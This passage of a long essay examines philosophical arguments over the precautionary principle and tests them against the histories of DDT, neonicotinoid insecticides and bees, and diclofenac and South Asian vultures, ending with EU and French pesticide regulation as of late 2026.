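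Both sprays are worth 3.1 on average (4 − 0.9 for A and 5.8 − 2.7 for B). A grower who accepts these values will regard the sprays as equally good, because B's better harvests exactly make up for its greater danger. But B is three times as likely to poison workers. If that difference is large enough to count, A is better under the precaution condition, so the sprays can't be equally good. Peterson's proof uses rough comparisons of likelihood instead of figures, and he concludes that the precaution condition must be rejected.

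Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but disputes the premises. They apply only when people can list the possible outcomes, whereas many supporters of the principle think precaution matters most when people can't. He also says that the trade-off condition assumes what Peterson needs to prove. Someone who believes that no harvest, however good, can make up for a higher chance of poisoned workers has already rejected that condition, and may have odd values but is not being inconsistent.

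Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares acts only by the most likely way each could prove fatal. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. To put figures on his example, suppose that one method would kill the team in a single situation, which has a 10 per cent chance of occurring, while the other would kill them in any of five separate situations, each with a 4 per cent chance. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 4 is less than 10, although that method's total chance of killing the team is 20 per cent, twice that of the first.

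Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that he could answer each objection, and suggested extending the proof to outcomes that people cannot rank. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his objections and doubted that anyone could extend the proof that way.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives a proof that drops the dominance and ordering conditions and replaces the trade-off condition with a much weaker one, which requires only that choosing the more dangerous option is permissible in at least one pair of options. He compares the total chance of the fatal outcome under each option, so the repair-team example does not affect his result. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, had already weakened the trade-off condition, but not as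 far.

Stewart's proof needs so few assumptions that it shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. A strict precautionary rule never allows a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for an ordinary benefit, and its critics think the exchange is sometimes acceptable. Most people accept such an exchange when they take a long drive for a holiday, unless they regard the extra danger as negligible. The proof does not count against a looser rule that gives catastrophes extra weight but still allows some trade-offs.

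Stewart's answer to the objection about unknown outcomes is less satisfying for a case like DDT. He says that a list of outcomes may be provisional and vague, but doubts that precaution has any interesting use without one. In 1945 even a vague list, such as "some harm to wildlife", would have covered the harm to falcons. But it would also have covered harm to wildlife from any other new insecticide, so it could not have helped an official choose among them.

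### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose one option yields 7 in the good case and 6 in the bad case, while another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, we choose the first, because 6 is better than 5. If the bad case has only a 1 per cent chance, we give up about 8 on average to avoid a possible loss of 1.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin as the core of a precautionary principle, but only under four conditions adapted from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

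The table applies the conditions to DDT.

| Condition | Farms, 1946 | Farms, 1962 | Houses in malarial areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Met | Met | Met for DDT's long-term effects |
| Little interest in further gains | Not met | Doubtful for cotton | Not met |
| Rejected options could be unacceptable | Doubtful | Arguably met | Doubtful for DDT, met for stopping it |
| Realistic threats | Met for fish, not for distant birds | Met for birds too | Met for malaria |

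In 1946 most farmers cared a great deal about what DDT could add to their harvests, and biologists expected mainly local harm. By 1962 the deaths of robins and grebes had shown that the threat to birds was realistic, but the second condition for using maximin, that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, was still the hardest to meet. It held for uses such as killing gnats that did not bite, but not for a cotton grower, who had good reason to want more than a poor crop. Where malaria was common, the worst outcome might well come from not spraying, so maximin could favour DDT.

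Steel's more general objection is that the conditions of Gardiner's rule make the decision easy. If a precaution requires giving up almost nothing and prevents a catastrophe, nearly any sensible rule recommends it. When the conditions don't hold, their recommendations differ, and Gardiner's rule does not show which to follow.

The encyclopedia gives an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, in which two cautious rules disagree. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink there. Hansson values that harm at −5 and the lake's death at −12. If the lake dies despite treatment, the total is −17 rather than −12, so someone following maximin would leave it untreated. Someone following minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best available choice, would treat the lake, because treatment can fall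 short by at most 5 while doing nothing can fall short by 7.

Stewart suggests a way to combine caution with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose officials think the chance that an insecticide is harmful is between 5 and 30 per cent, and cannot narrow the range.

| Policy | If harmless | If harmful | Average at 5% | Average at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide use | +10 | −70 | +6 | −14 |
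| Limited use | +4 | −6 | +3.5 | +1 |
| No use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin picks the no-use policy. Stewart's rule first keeps only the policies that are best at some probability within the range, which removes the no-use policy. It then picks the limited-use policy, whose worst average within the range is better than that of any other remaining policy.

Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then choosing the highest average. If −70 counts as a catastrophe, their rule also leads to limited use. But if the range were only 1 to 5 per cent, wide use would have the highest average throughout, and Stewart's rule would allow it while Bartha's would not. Lara Buchak thinks people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities, so precaution need not depend on uncertainty.

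These rules would have served an official in 1946 better than plain maximin because they allow partial restrictions. Someone still has to decide what range of probabilities is reasonable.

### Harm that could spread everywhere

In 2014 Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues proposed strict precaution for a narrow class of dangers. They would forbid an activity if its harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, and leave local dangers to cost-benefit analysis. They counted genetically modified crops among the systemic dangers and most nuclear accidents among the local ones.

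The main reason for precaution, which Read states in LSE's *Risky Business*, is that a ruined system cannot recover. Small chances of ruin add up. If each of 1,000 new technologies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A regulator who approved each one because its expected benefits exceeded its expected harm would never notice this cumulative risk. Read adds that greater uncertainty makes precaution more urgent because it leaves more room for severe harm.

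This answers part of Sunstein's charge, because most side effects of regulation are local and do not threaten ruin. *The case for strong limits on the precautionary principle*, from the free-market think tank Institut Molinari, even cites Taleb in favour of limits.

Taleb's argument is most open to criticism over which dangers belong in the strict class. Sunstein had noted that many people expected refusing genetically modified crops to cause numerous deaths, with a small chance of many more. If a remote possibility of ruin is enough to forbid the crops, someone can describe an equally remote possibility of ruin from forbidding them, and Manson's objection applies again. Taleb's argument therefore needs evidence that ruin is plausible from growing the crops but not from forbidding them.

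The calculation also assumes that each technology is equally dangerous. If people learn from each one and halve the danger of the next, the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 0.2 per cent.

DDT fits the strict class only in part. It spread around the world, could not be recalled, and harmed falcons on two continents at once. But many of those falcon populations recovered after its use fell, so the harm was not ruin in Taleb's sense. If the strict rule covers any substance that spreads widely and cannot be recalled, it would have applied to DDT once researchers found it in the Antarctic. If the rule requires a believable threat of permanent collapse, it might never have applied, and much of the damage would have happened anyway.

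### Precaution as a rule of procedure or of evidence

Some philosophers avoid these problems by denying that the principle is a rule for choosing between options. On one procedural reading, the Rio version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A rule read this way does not determine which act to choose, so Peterson's proof does not apply to it.

Other procedural versions set out the steps of a decision. Joel Tickner's has six, including identifying the people affected, assigning responsibility and looking for alternatives to the risky activity. Who bears the burden of proof also affects what people learn, because a maker whose product is legal until somebody proves harm may prefer not to find out whether it is harmful.

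Per Sandin, a Swedish philosopher, objects that a long list of procedures soon stops being a principle. Procedures also cannot settle a disagreement about values. Sweeney and Ruckelshaus, for example, worked from the same hearings but reached opposite decisions about using DDT on cotton.

On the evidential reading, precaution is about what officials should believe, or assume, before they decide. Peterson defends a version in which officials facing a possible danger should aim for beliefs that are likely to protect health, even if these are less likely to be true. This means accepting more false positives to avoid false negatives. Harris and Holm object that giving extra weight to evidence of harm will distort what people know in the long run. Stephen John, a philosopher of public health, would therefore use the lower standard of proof only in regulation, while scientists continue to guard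 against false positives in their ordinary work.

Safety factors are a familiar example. Toxicologists often take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. If officials in 1946 had used the same factor to protect birds, and had relied on tests in field mice, the limit would have been 10 ppm, because the mice showed no apparent effect from food with 0.1 per cent (1,000 ppm) DDT. Yet mallards' eggshells thin with only 3 ppm of DDE in their food. Bobwhite quail would have been a better guide. Some died at the lowest dose tested, 50 ppm, which would have led to a limit of 0.5 ppm. A large safety factor can therefore make up for measuring the wrong effect, but only if the test animal is sensitive enough.

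Manson warns that Steel would count the same harm two or three times by applying precaution to procedure, evidence and choice together. If scientists make a limit ten times stricter to be safe and regulators then do the same, the limit ends up a hundred times stricter, though nobody chose that margin. Regulators can avoid this if scientists state how much caution their figures already include.

### The proactionary alternative

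In the mid-2000s the philosopher Max More proposed a proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. It starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. Under his principle, people should also count the benefits a restriction would prevent, compare a new technology with existing dangers, and respond in proportion. He argues that people learn by trying things, and that a strict precautionary rule would have blocked many of the discoveries they now depend on.

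The last two requirements are close to Steel's, and Steel could accept them. He and More disagree mainly over who must prove what while the evidence is poor. More's position is strongest when users notice mistakes quickly and can undo them, as with a program that crashes. People learned from experience with DDT, but slowly, and they could not remove the residues.

Registration under protest, which the American pesticide law of 1947 allowed, shows what More's burden of proof can mean in practice. More would also have wanted an objective study of the risks, but the law did not require one, and the people best able to fund it had the least reason to do so. His principle includes no rule for who should pay for such a study when the product is already selling well.

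## Since 1990: whether the lessons worked on later chemicals

Imidacloprid, the first of the neonicotinoid insecticides, went on sale in 1991. By then regulators in rich countries tested new pesticides for much of what had gone wrong with DDT, and imidacloprid did well on those tests. It does not build up in fat, animals get rid of it within days, and it is far less poisonous to mammals than to insects. Yet in 2018, 27 years after it went on sale, the European Union banned outdoor use of imidacloprid and two other neonicotinoids because of the danger to bees. The United States had taken just as long to ban DDT.

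### An insecticide inside the plant

Neonicotinoids block a receptor in insects' nerves and bind much more weakly to the version in birds and mammals. They dissolve in water, so a plant takes them up through its roots and carries them into its leaves, pollen and nectar. Manufacturers usually coat seeds with them, which protects the seedlings from beetles and aphids without spraying.

This removed spray drift, but a crop typically takes up only about 5 per cent of the coating, and most of the rest stays in the soil or washes into water. Published half-lives in soil range from weeks to more than 1,000 days. With a half-life of 1,000 days, 78 per cent of each dose remains after a year, and a field sown with coated seed every spring eventually holds about 4.5 doses. Neonicotinoids can last in soil nearly as long as DDT does in some places, but they do not meet the bioaccumulation criterion, the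 other half of the Stockholm screen. Imidacloprid is only about four times as concentrated in octanol as in water, compared with eight million times for DDT.

The standard safety test for bees measured the dose that kills half of them within a couple of days. European regulators divided the amount sprayed, in grams per hectare, by that lethal dose, in micrograms per bee, and asked for further tests if the result exceeded 50. This made sense for a spray that lands on bees, but not for a coated seed, which lies underground.

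A lethal dose is also a poor guide to what happens to a bee that drinks slightly contaminated nectar for weeks. About 3.7 nanograms of imidacloprid, swallowed at once, will kill a honeybee. Nectar from treated crops often contains around 2 nanograms per gram, so a bee would have to drink some 18 times her own weight in one meal to reach that dose. A busy forager might use 0.4 grams of nectar a day, which contains about a fifth of the lethal dose, and she breaks most of it down overnight. The lethal-dose test did not measure whether she could still find her way home.

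By 1994, French beekeepers had noticed that bees were failing to return from sunflowers grown from insecticide-coated seed. Detecting the problem took about three years, compared with 11 for the thinning of peregrine eggshells, because beekeepers count their bees and lose money when the bees die. France suspended the use of the coating on sunflowers in 1999. Proving the cause took much longer than detecting the problem.

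### Experiments on bees in the field

Companies had run field trials and found no harm to honeybee colonies. In 2011 James Cresswell, a biologist at the University of Exeter, combined 14 earlier studies and estimated that realistic doses of imidacloprid would kill few bees but reduce their performance by 6 to 20 per cent. He then calculated that the published field trials were too small to detect a loss of that size, a weakness they shared with the Patuxent shrew count 65 years earlier.

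Two experiments published in *Science* in 2012 changed the argument. In one, Mickaël Henry and colleagues in France glued radio tags to 653 honeybees, gave some of them 1.34 nanograms of thiamethoxam, another neonicotinoid, and released them up to a kilometre from the hive. They estimated that the insecticide caused the loss of 10 per cent of the dosed bees in familiar areas and 32 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Critics replied that the bees had received a normal day's intake in a single dose, and that a colony in spring raises enough workers to replace such losses.

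In Britain, Penelope Whitehorn and colleagues studied 75 bumblebee colonies. They fed some of them imidacloprid for two weeks, at levels found in oilseed rape, and then put all the colonies outdoors for six weeks. The untreated colonies produced an average of nearly 14 new queens each, compared with 2 for those on the lower dose and 1.4 for those on the higher dose. Only queens survive the winter, so this could matter a great deal even if few workers died. The main doubt is that the bees had no other food during the dosing, whereas wild bees can visit untreated flowers.

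The British government commissioned its own field study, which found no clear effect, but the colonies at the control site turned out to contain thiamethoxam. Dave Goulson, one of Whitehorn's co-authors, reanalysed the data in 2015 and found that colonies with more residue had grown less and produced fewer queens.

Better evidence came from southern Sweden in the same year. Maj Rundlöf and colleagues matched 16 fields of spring oilseed rape in eight pairs and randomly chose one field in each pair to get seed coated with clothianidin and a second insecticide. The treated fields had about half as many wild bees, and bumblebee colonies beside them hardly grew. Solitary mason bees built nests at six of the eight untreated fields and at none of the treated ones. If the coating made no difference, the chance that all six fields with nests would be the untreated ones in their pairs would be 1 in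 64.

Honeybee colonies at the same fields showed no significant harm. The researchers calculated that they could have detected only a change of about 20 per cent or more, so a smaller loss remained possible. Honeybees may also withstand losses better than solitary bees. A honeybee colony has tens of thousands of workers and can lose many of them, while a solitary bee that dies leaves her nest unfinished. Regulators had used the honeybee to represent all bees.

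Bayer and Syngenta paid for the largest experiment, which covered 33 sites in Britain, Germany and Hungary. Ben Woodcock and colleagues reported in 2017 that Hungarian honeybee colonies near clothianidin-treated rape had 24 per cent fewer workers the following spring. German colonies were not harmed, and so many British hives died that the comparison there was weak. Across the three countries, wild bees reproduced less where their nests contained more neonicotinoid residue. Some of that residue was imidacloprid, which was not used in the experiment and must have come from earlier crops or neighbouring land.

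The companies objected that of 258 comparisons, 9 showed harm, 7 showed a benefit and nearly all the others showed no significant effect. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant results from that many comparisons. The objection is fair against the country-by-country findings on honeybees, but much weaker against the Swedish experiment, which had fewer comparisons, random assignment and a large effect on wild bees.

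### The restrictions of 2013 and 2018

In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, reported that some uses of imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam posed high acute risks to honeybees, and that there was too little evidence to judge others. Fifteen of the 27 member states voted for restrictions. There was no binding majority for or against, and the Commission imposed them. From December 2013 farmers could no longer use the three insecticides on crops that attract bees, such as rape, sunflower and maize. In 2018, after EFSA had reviewed more than 1,500 studies, the EU extended the ban to all outdoor crops. The approvals of all three have since lapsed.

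Bayer and Syngenta sued, and in May 2018 the EU's General Court upheld the 2013 restrictions. The judges accepted that the precautionary principle let the Commission act before anybody had proved how serious the risk was. On the same day they annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an unrelated insecticide also used on seeds, because the Commission had not assessed what they would cost. Even when acting as a precaution, officials had to consider the costs, as the Commission had told them to in a communication of 2000.

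It is hard to say whether bees have recovered, because residues persist, farmers use other insecticides, and few countries counted wild bees beforehand. There is a little evidence of recovery among birds. Thomas Perrot and colleagues reported in 2025 that insect-eating birds in France had increased by 2 or 3 per cent within about four years of the country's ban, a small change that could have other causes.

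### What farmers lost

The cost varied by crop and country. A manufacturer-funded study estimated that Europe lost about 4 per cent of its rapeseed, and that this loss, lower quality and extra spraying together cost nearly €900 million a year. An independent survey of farmers in several EU countries found that many had switched to other seed coatings or sprayed more pyrethroids. In England flea beetles were already resistant to pyrethroids. The British area of oilseed rape fell by more than half between 2012 and 2021, though dry autumns also contributed to the decline.

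American soybean growers got much less for their money. Spyridon Mourtzinis and colleagues (2019) combined 194 randomised field trials from 14 states and found that neonicotinoid seed coatings seldom raised yields enough to cover their cost. In Quebec, trials in 84 maize and soybean fields found no difference in yield between coated and uncoated seed, and pests were numerous enough to justify treatment in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Growers buy coated seed as a kind of insurance, before anyone can know whether pests will come, so the insecticide goes into every field they sow with it.

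The growers' case for neonicotinoids is strongest for sugar beet, because aphids carry viruses that turn the leaves yellow and stunt the root. France banned neonicotinoids from September 2018. Two years later these viruses helped to cut the national beet harvest by nearly 30 per cent, and parliament let growers use coated seed again. Yet in 2018 the French health agency Anses had found at least one non-chemical alternative for 78 per cent of the uses it examined. A method that works in an ordinary year may still fail in a bad one. Organic beet growers in northern France told RTL's *On laisse faire la nature* (2026) that they manage without these insecticides, though with more work and lower yields, but a few farms cannot show what would happen across a whole region during an outbreak.

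Britain tried a compromise from 2021 to 2024, when the government gave beet growers emergency permission to use thiamethoxam only if a forecast of virus infection passed a threshold. In 2021 the forecast was 8.4 per cent, below the threshold of 9, so nobody used it. Growers used it in the other three years, and could not plant flowering crops on the same land for 32 months afterwards. This policy tied use of the chemical to evidence that it was needed that year, which the makers of coated soybean seed never had to provide.

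### The law at the end of 2026

In January 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that governments may not issue emergency permits for seed treated with a substance the EU has expressly banned for treating seed. The ruling ended the French exception for beet. People in France then argued over two insecticides that the EU still allows but France had banned: acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid, and flupyradifurone, which acts in a similar way.

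A 2025 law would have allowed acetamiprid again, but the Constitutional Council struck that part down. Parliament tried again the next summer with narrower wording. According to *Urgence agricole*, from the French parliamentary channel LCP, the National Assembly voted 296 to 224 to let Anses grant exceptions for both substances, and Jean-René Cazeneuve, one of the members who reported on the bill to the Assembly, told deputies that "science will decide". The Senate gave the bill final approval on 21 July (David, 2026, *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d'urgence agricole*).

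The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 14 August. As quoted in LCP's *Acétamipride*, it accepted that the two substances affect pollinators, birds, water and soil and carry risks for human health, but held that protecting farm production from grave dangers and unfair competition was a legitimate public aim. It set conditions on where an exception may apply and how long Anses has to decide. LCP's *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission* reports that acetamiprid may return only for hazelnuts, and flupyradifurone only for apples, cherries and sugar beet, and that on 21 October a committee rejected a bill to repeal these exceptions. Mathilde Panot, who defended the bill, complained that France had written the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005 and had been weakening it ever since.

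On 24 November, the council that supervises neonicotinoids in France backed an exception for flupyradifurone on beet, despite reservations from the national agricultural research institute, according to the campaign group Générations Futures' *Betteraves sucrières* (2026). Anses had not decided by December, and its decision is due in mid-January, according to Boursorama's *L'Anses rendra mi-janvier sa décision sur la réintroduction d'un insecticide* (2026). Grepinet (2026), in *la France est le pays d’Europe qui autorise le plus de pesticides*, counted more than 130 exceptions that the farm ministry granted for banned pesticides in 2025, the most in Europe.

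The United States has not matched Europe's restrictions on neonicotinoids. In 2022 the EPA concluded that each of the three main neonicotinoids was likely to harm at least some individuals of two-thirds or more of the protected species it examined, yet all three remain on sale. Coating seed is the most common way of using them, but it gets the least scrutiny because coated seed does not itself need registration as a pesticide. New York and Vermont have passed laws that will ban most neonicotinoid-coated maize, soybean and wheat seed from 2029.

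| Place | Imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam outdoors | Acetamiprid |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Banned | Allowed |
| France | Banned | Banned; exceptions possible for hazelnuts |
| Britain | Banned; government refused the beet permit in 2025 | Allowed |
| United States | Allowed, with limits in some states | Allowed |

### Vultures and a painkiller for cattle

Diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug used in people and cattle, nearly wiped out the vultures of South Asia. Unlike the neonicotinoids, which met one of the criteria written with DDT in mind, diclofenac met none. Cattle clear it within days, it does not build up from prey to predator, and it breaks down quickly in soil.

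Indian farmers began giving the drug to livestock on a large scale in about 1994, after cheap generic versions appeared. Many Hindus do not eat beef, so people left dead cattle out for vultures, which could strip a carcass in less than an hour. Between 1992 and 2007, the white-rumped vulture, once among the most common large birds of prey in the world, declined by 99.9 per cent in India, and two related species declined by about 97 per cent.

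Biologists first suspected an infectious disease, a reasonable guess for a sudden die-off across a whole region. Lindsay Oaks, an American veterinary microbiologist, and colleagues examined dead vultures in Pakistan and found that 85 per cent had visceral gout, a coating of uric acid crystals that forms when the kidneys fail. They looked for viruses, bacteria, heavy metals and pesticides but found no explanation. They then considered the vultures' food and asked vets and druggists which of the livestock medicines they sold could damage kidneys, which led them to diclofenac.

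Their 2004 paper gave strong evidence that diclofenac was the cause. All 25 vultures with gout that they tested had the drug in their kidneys, and none of the 13 without gout did. The researchers also fed 20 captive vultures meat from buffalo and goats that had been given diclofenac, and 13 of the birds died of kidney failure. They identified the cause about ten years after heavy use began, less than half the time it took with DDT, largely because they had dead birds to examine.

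In the same year Rhys Green and colleagues calculated that a lethal dose in only 1 in 130 to 1 in 760 carcasses was enough to cause the observed decline, because vultures eat so often. If a bird feeds every three days, it has about 120 meals a year, and if one carcass in 200 is lethal, its chance of surviving them all is 0.995¹²⁰, or 55 per cent, even if no residue accumulates in its body. A survey of nearly 2,000 dead livestock in India later found diclofenac in 10 per cent, though not always at a lethal level.

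Better tests might not have caught the danger to vultures either. Environmental tests of veterinary drugs dealt mainly with what reaches soil and water in dung, and nobody had considered scavengers eating the carcasses of treated animals. Even a company that tested the drug on vultures could have chosen the wrong species, because American turkey vultures survive more than 100 times the dose that kills Asian vultures.

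India, Nepal and Pakistan banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006, two years after the discovery that it was killing vultures, and Bangladesh followed in 2010. The ban caused little disruption because researchers had quickly found a substitute, meloxicam, that is safe for vultures. But vets kept using large vials of diclofenac meant for people, and by 2007–08 the share of contaminated carcasses in India had fallen only to 6.5 per cent. Other painkillers were also dangerous to vultures, but India did not ban ketoprofen and aceclofenac for animals until 2023. Vulture numbers have begun to recover in Nepal, but the birds remain scarce in India.

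The least excusable part happened in Europe, after diclofenac's danger to vultures, its mechanism and a substitute were all in the literature. Spain, which has most of the continent's vultures, authorised the drug for livestock in 2013, nine years after Oaks's paper. A young cinereous vulture died of it there in 2020.

### Half a million human deaths?

Without vultures, carcasses rotted or fed stray dogs, which carry rabies. In 2024 the economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated in the *American Economic Review* how many people died as a result. They used habitat maps to separate Indian districts likely to have had many vultures from those likely to have had few, and compared death rates in the two groups before and after 1994.

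The comparison subtracts the change in death rates elsewhere from the change in vulture districts. If, hypothetically, deaths fell from 10 to 9.4 per 1,000 people in vulture districts and from 10 to 9 elsewhere, the gap of 0.4 per 1,000 would count as the effect of losing the birds, even though mortality improved in both. The actual gap was more than 4 per cent of the death rate. For 2000 to 2005, that is about 104,000 extra deaths a year, or half a million in all. At a value of $665,000 per life, an earlier estimate for India, the annual loss is $69 billion.

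Death rates in the two groups had not been diverging before 1994, which supports the result. Sales of rabies vaccine and counts of stray dogs rose in the vulture districts, and rivers there became dirtier. But the study uses habitat maps instead of bird counts, and its death records were far from complete. If some districts improved their registration of deaths faster than others, the difference would look like extra deaths. India's economy was also changing rapidly and unevenly in the 1990s.

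Anil Markandya and colleagues (2008) had earlier used dog numbers and bites to estimate about 48,000 extra rabies deaths over 14 years, or about 3,400 a year. That is about 3 per cent of Frank and Sudarshan's figure. Either most of the deaths came from dirty water and other infections, for which the evidence is thinner, or one of the estimates is badly wrong. Like others, I find the direction of the effect much easier to believe than its size.

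### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected cases like these in two reports. *Late lessons from early warnings* covered 14 in 2001, including asbestos, PCBs and mad cow disease, and a second volume added 20 more in 2013, including DDT and the French dispute over bees and seed coatings. The first volume drew 12 lessons, including that governments should plan for ignorance as well as risk, pay for long-term monitoring, look for blind spots in the science, test under real conditions, and examine a product's claimed benefits as closely as its dangers. It also recommended comparing alternatives, listening to people with local knowledge, keeping regulators independent of industry, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern.

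Most of this advice fits the later cases well. Beekeepers had relevant local knowledge, field trials on coated seed were too small to reflect real conditions, and nobody checked whether soybean growers benefited. The advice to look for blind spots is harder to follow because it gives a drug regulator no specific reason to consider vultures.

The editors chose cases they already knew had gone wrong, so the book cannot show how often early warnings prove right. If scientists issued 1,000 warnings, a book about 14 of the correct ones would read the same whether 50 or 900 had proved right. Officials need to know that rate, and how much harm a false alarm does, to set a threshold for acting, but the case studies supply neither.

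In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to fill the gap. They collected and checked 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false positives. In many cases the risk was real, in some it was still in dispute, and in others the government had never regulated anything. They found only four cases in which officials had restricted something harmless or taken costly steps against a danger that did not materialize: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight.

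This is a good answer to the critics who compiled the lists, since 84 of their 88 examples were poor ones, but it does not show that false positives are rare. The critics had picked famous scares, and the two reviewers, who both favour precaution, decided which were genuine false positives. A case still in dispute may prove to be a false alarm. The most common kind of false positive may also go unrecorded, because a company that drops a harmless product during testing seldom tells anyone, and few people pay to test whether a chemical was safe once it is off the market. To measure the rate, researchers would have to take all the warnings issued in a given year, before knowing how they turned out, and follow them for decades.

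### What registration tests now cover

A company trying to register DDT today would fail early. In the standard bird reproduction test, mallards or bobwhite quail eat feed containing the chemical for about 20 weeks, before and during laying, and researchers measure cracked eggs, shell thickness, hatching and chick survival. Mallards' shells thin at 3 ppm of DDE, so this test would probably have detected the harm that the Patuxent biologists missed.

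Testers also no longer have to wait for a slowly accumulating chemical to reach its final concentration in fish. They expose the fish for about four weeks, move them to clean water and measure how fast the residue disappears. They then calculate the final concentration by dividing the rate of uptake by the rate of loss. Fish that lost 0.35 per cent of their DDT a day would still have 91 per cent of it after four weeks in clean water, which would be enough to warn testers that the chemical builds up.

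Pesticide approval is no longer permanent. The EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, and American makers must report harmful effects they learn of. The EU has generally approved substances for 10 years and renewed them for up to 15. It also requires evidence of how they affect bee colonies. International guidelines have covered acute tests on bumblebees and ten-day feeding tests on honeybees since 2017.

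Mixtures remain a weak point, as they were when Carson wrote. In laboratory tests published in 2004, Takao Iwasa and colleagues found that a common fungicide made acetamiprid 244 times as toxic to honeybees. On its own, acetamiprid is hundreds of times less toxic on contact than imidacloprid, which is the main reason the EU still allows it. With the fungicide, its lethal dose fell to about 29 nanograms, almost the same as for thiamethoxam, which the EU has banned. But the laboratory bees received a large dose of fungicide directly on their bodies, and caged bees on treated alfalfa were hardly harmed.

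Indirect effects are harder still to test for, because laboratory birds are given all the food they want. Caspar Hallmann and colleagues found in 2014 that insect-eating birds in the Netherlands declined by 3.5 per cent a year where surface water contained more than 20 nanograms of imidacloprid per litre. In Lake Shinji, in Japan, the annual smelt catch fell from about 240 tonnes to 22 after rice farmers began using neonicotinoids in 1993, and the tiny animals the fish ate nearly disappeared. Both studies are correlations, and other things changed too, but the American entomologists' committee had predicted in 1947 that nestlings would go hungry.

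Regulators approve a pesticide based on trials in single fields, but farmers may then use it on millions of hectares. In 2017 Alice Milner and Ian Boyd, then a chief scientific adviser to the British government, pointed out in *Science* that regulators set no limit on the total used in a landscape and hardly monitor the effects. They wanted something like the system that tracks the side effects of medicines. A later European study placed 316 bumblebee colonies at 106 farmland sites in eight countries and found that colonies with more pesticide risk in their pollen grew less and produced fewer young. This could happen even if farmers followed every label, because each label covers only one product.

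### Review periods in dispute

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing ten food-safety laws in a package known as Omnibus X. It wanted to cut paperwork while keeping standards high. According to a campaigner cited in *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026), the pesticide clauses would give most substances unlimited approval, allow dangerous ones with no substitute to stay on the market for up to three more years, and give national authorities less freedom to use the latest independent research.

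Member states softened the first of these. According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026), their position of 30 September 2026 keeps unlimited approval for low-risk substances and approves most others for 15 years at first and 25 on renewal. It also tightens one rule, lowering permitted residues in imported food to practically zero for particularly hazardous pesticides, including some that endanger honeybees. PAN Europe, a network of campaign groups, still considers the overall effect a serious loss of protection in its statement *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026).

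Officials can act before an approval expires. The restrictions of 2013 came from a special review that the Commission ordered when new studies appeared. But thiacloprid, another neonicotinoid, lost its approval in 2020 when it came up for renewal, a stage at which the maker has to supply data and show that the substance still meets the standard. Without an expiry date, the burden of finding grounds for a review moves from the company to the public. With a 25-year approval, a substance could go about as long without a full review as DDT went from its release to the American ban.

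The Commission does need to deal with EFSA's long backlog. But in September, 573 researchers and doctors asked Parliament to pause the package pending an independent assessment. According to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026), their letter cites EFSA's own statement that a modest increase in resources could speed up the work considerably. If that is right, the expense of hiring more assessors would be small compared with the harm of leaving old approvals unexamined or keeping safer products waiting. UN Special Procedures (2026), a group of independent human rights experts, wrote to the EU in October with concerns about farm workers and their families.

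Parliament has been stricter than the Commission on individual residues. Its Environment Committee voted in September against higher limits for flupyradifurone in rapeseed, according to PAN Europe's *Flupyradifurone* (2026). On 1 December it voted against higher limits for acetamiprid in honey, plums and other foods, according to PAN Europe's *Acetamiprid in food* (2026). Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026) reported that Parliament will not vote on the whole package before 2027, although the member states had hoped for a deal by the end of 2026.
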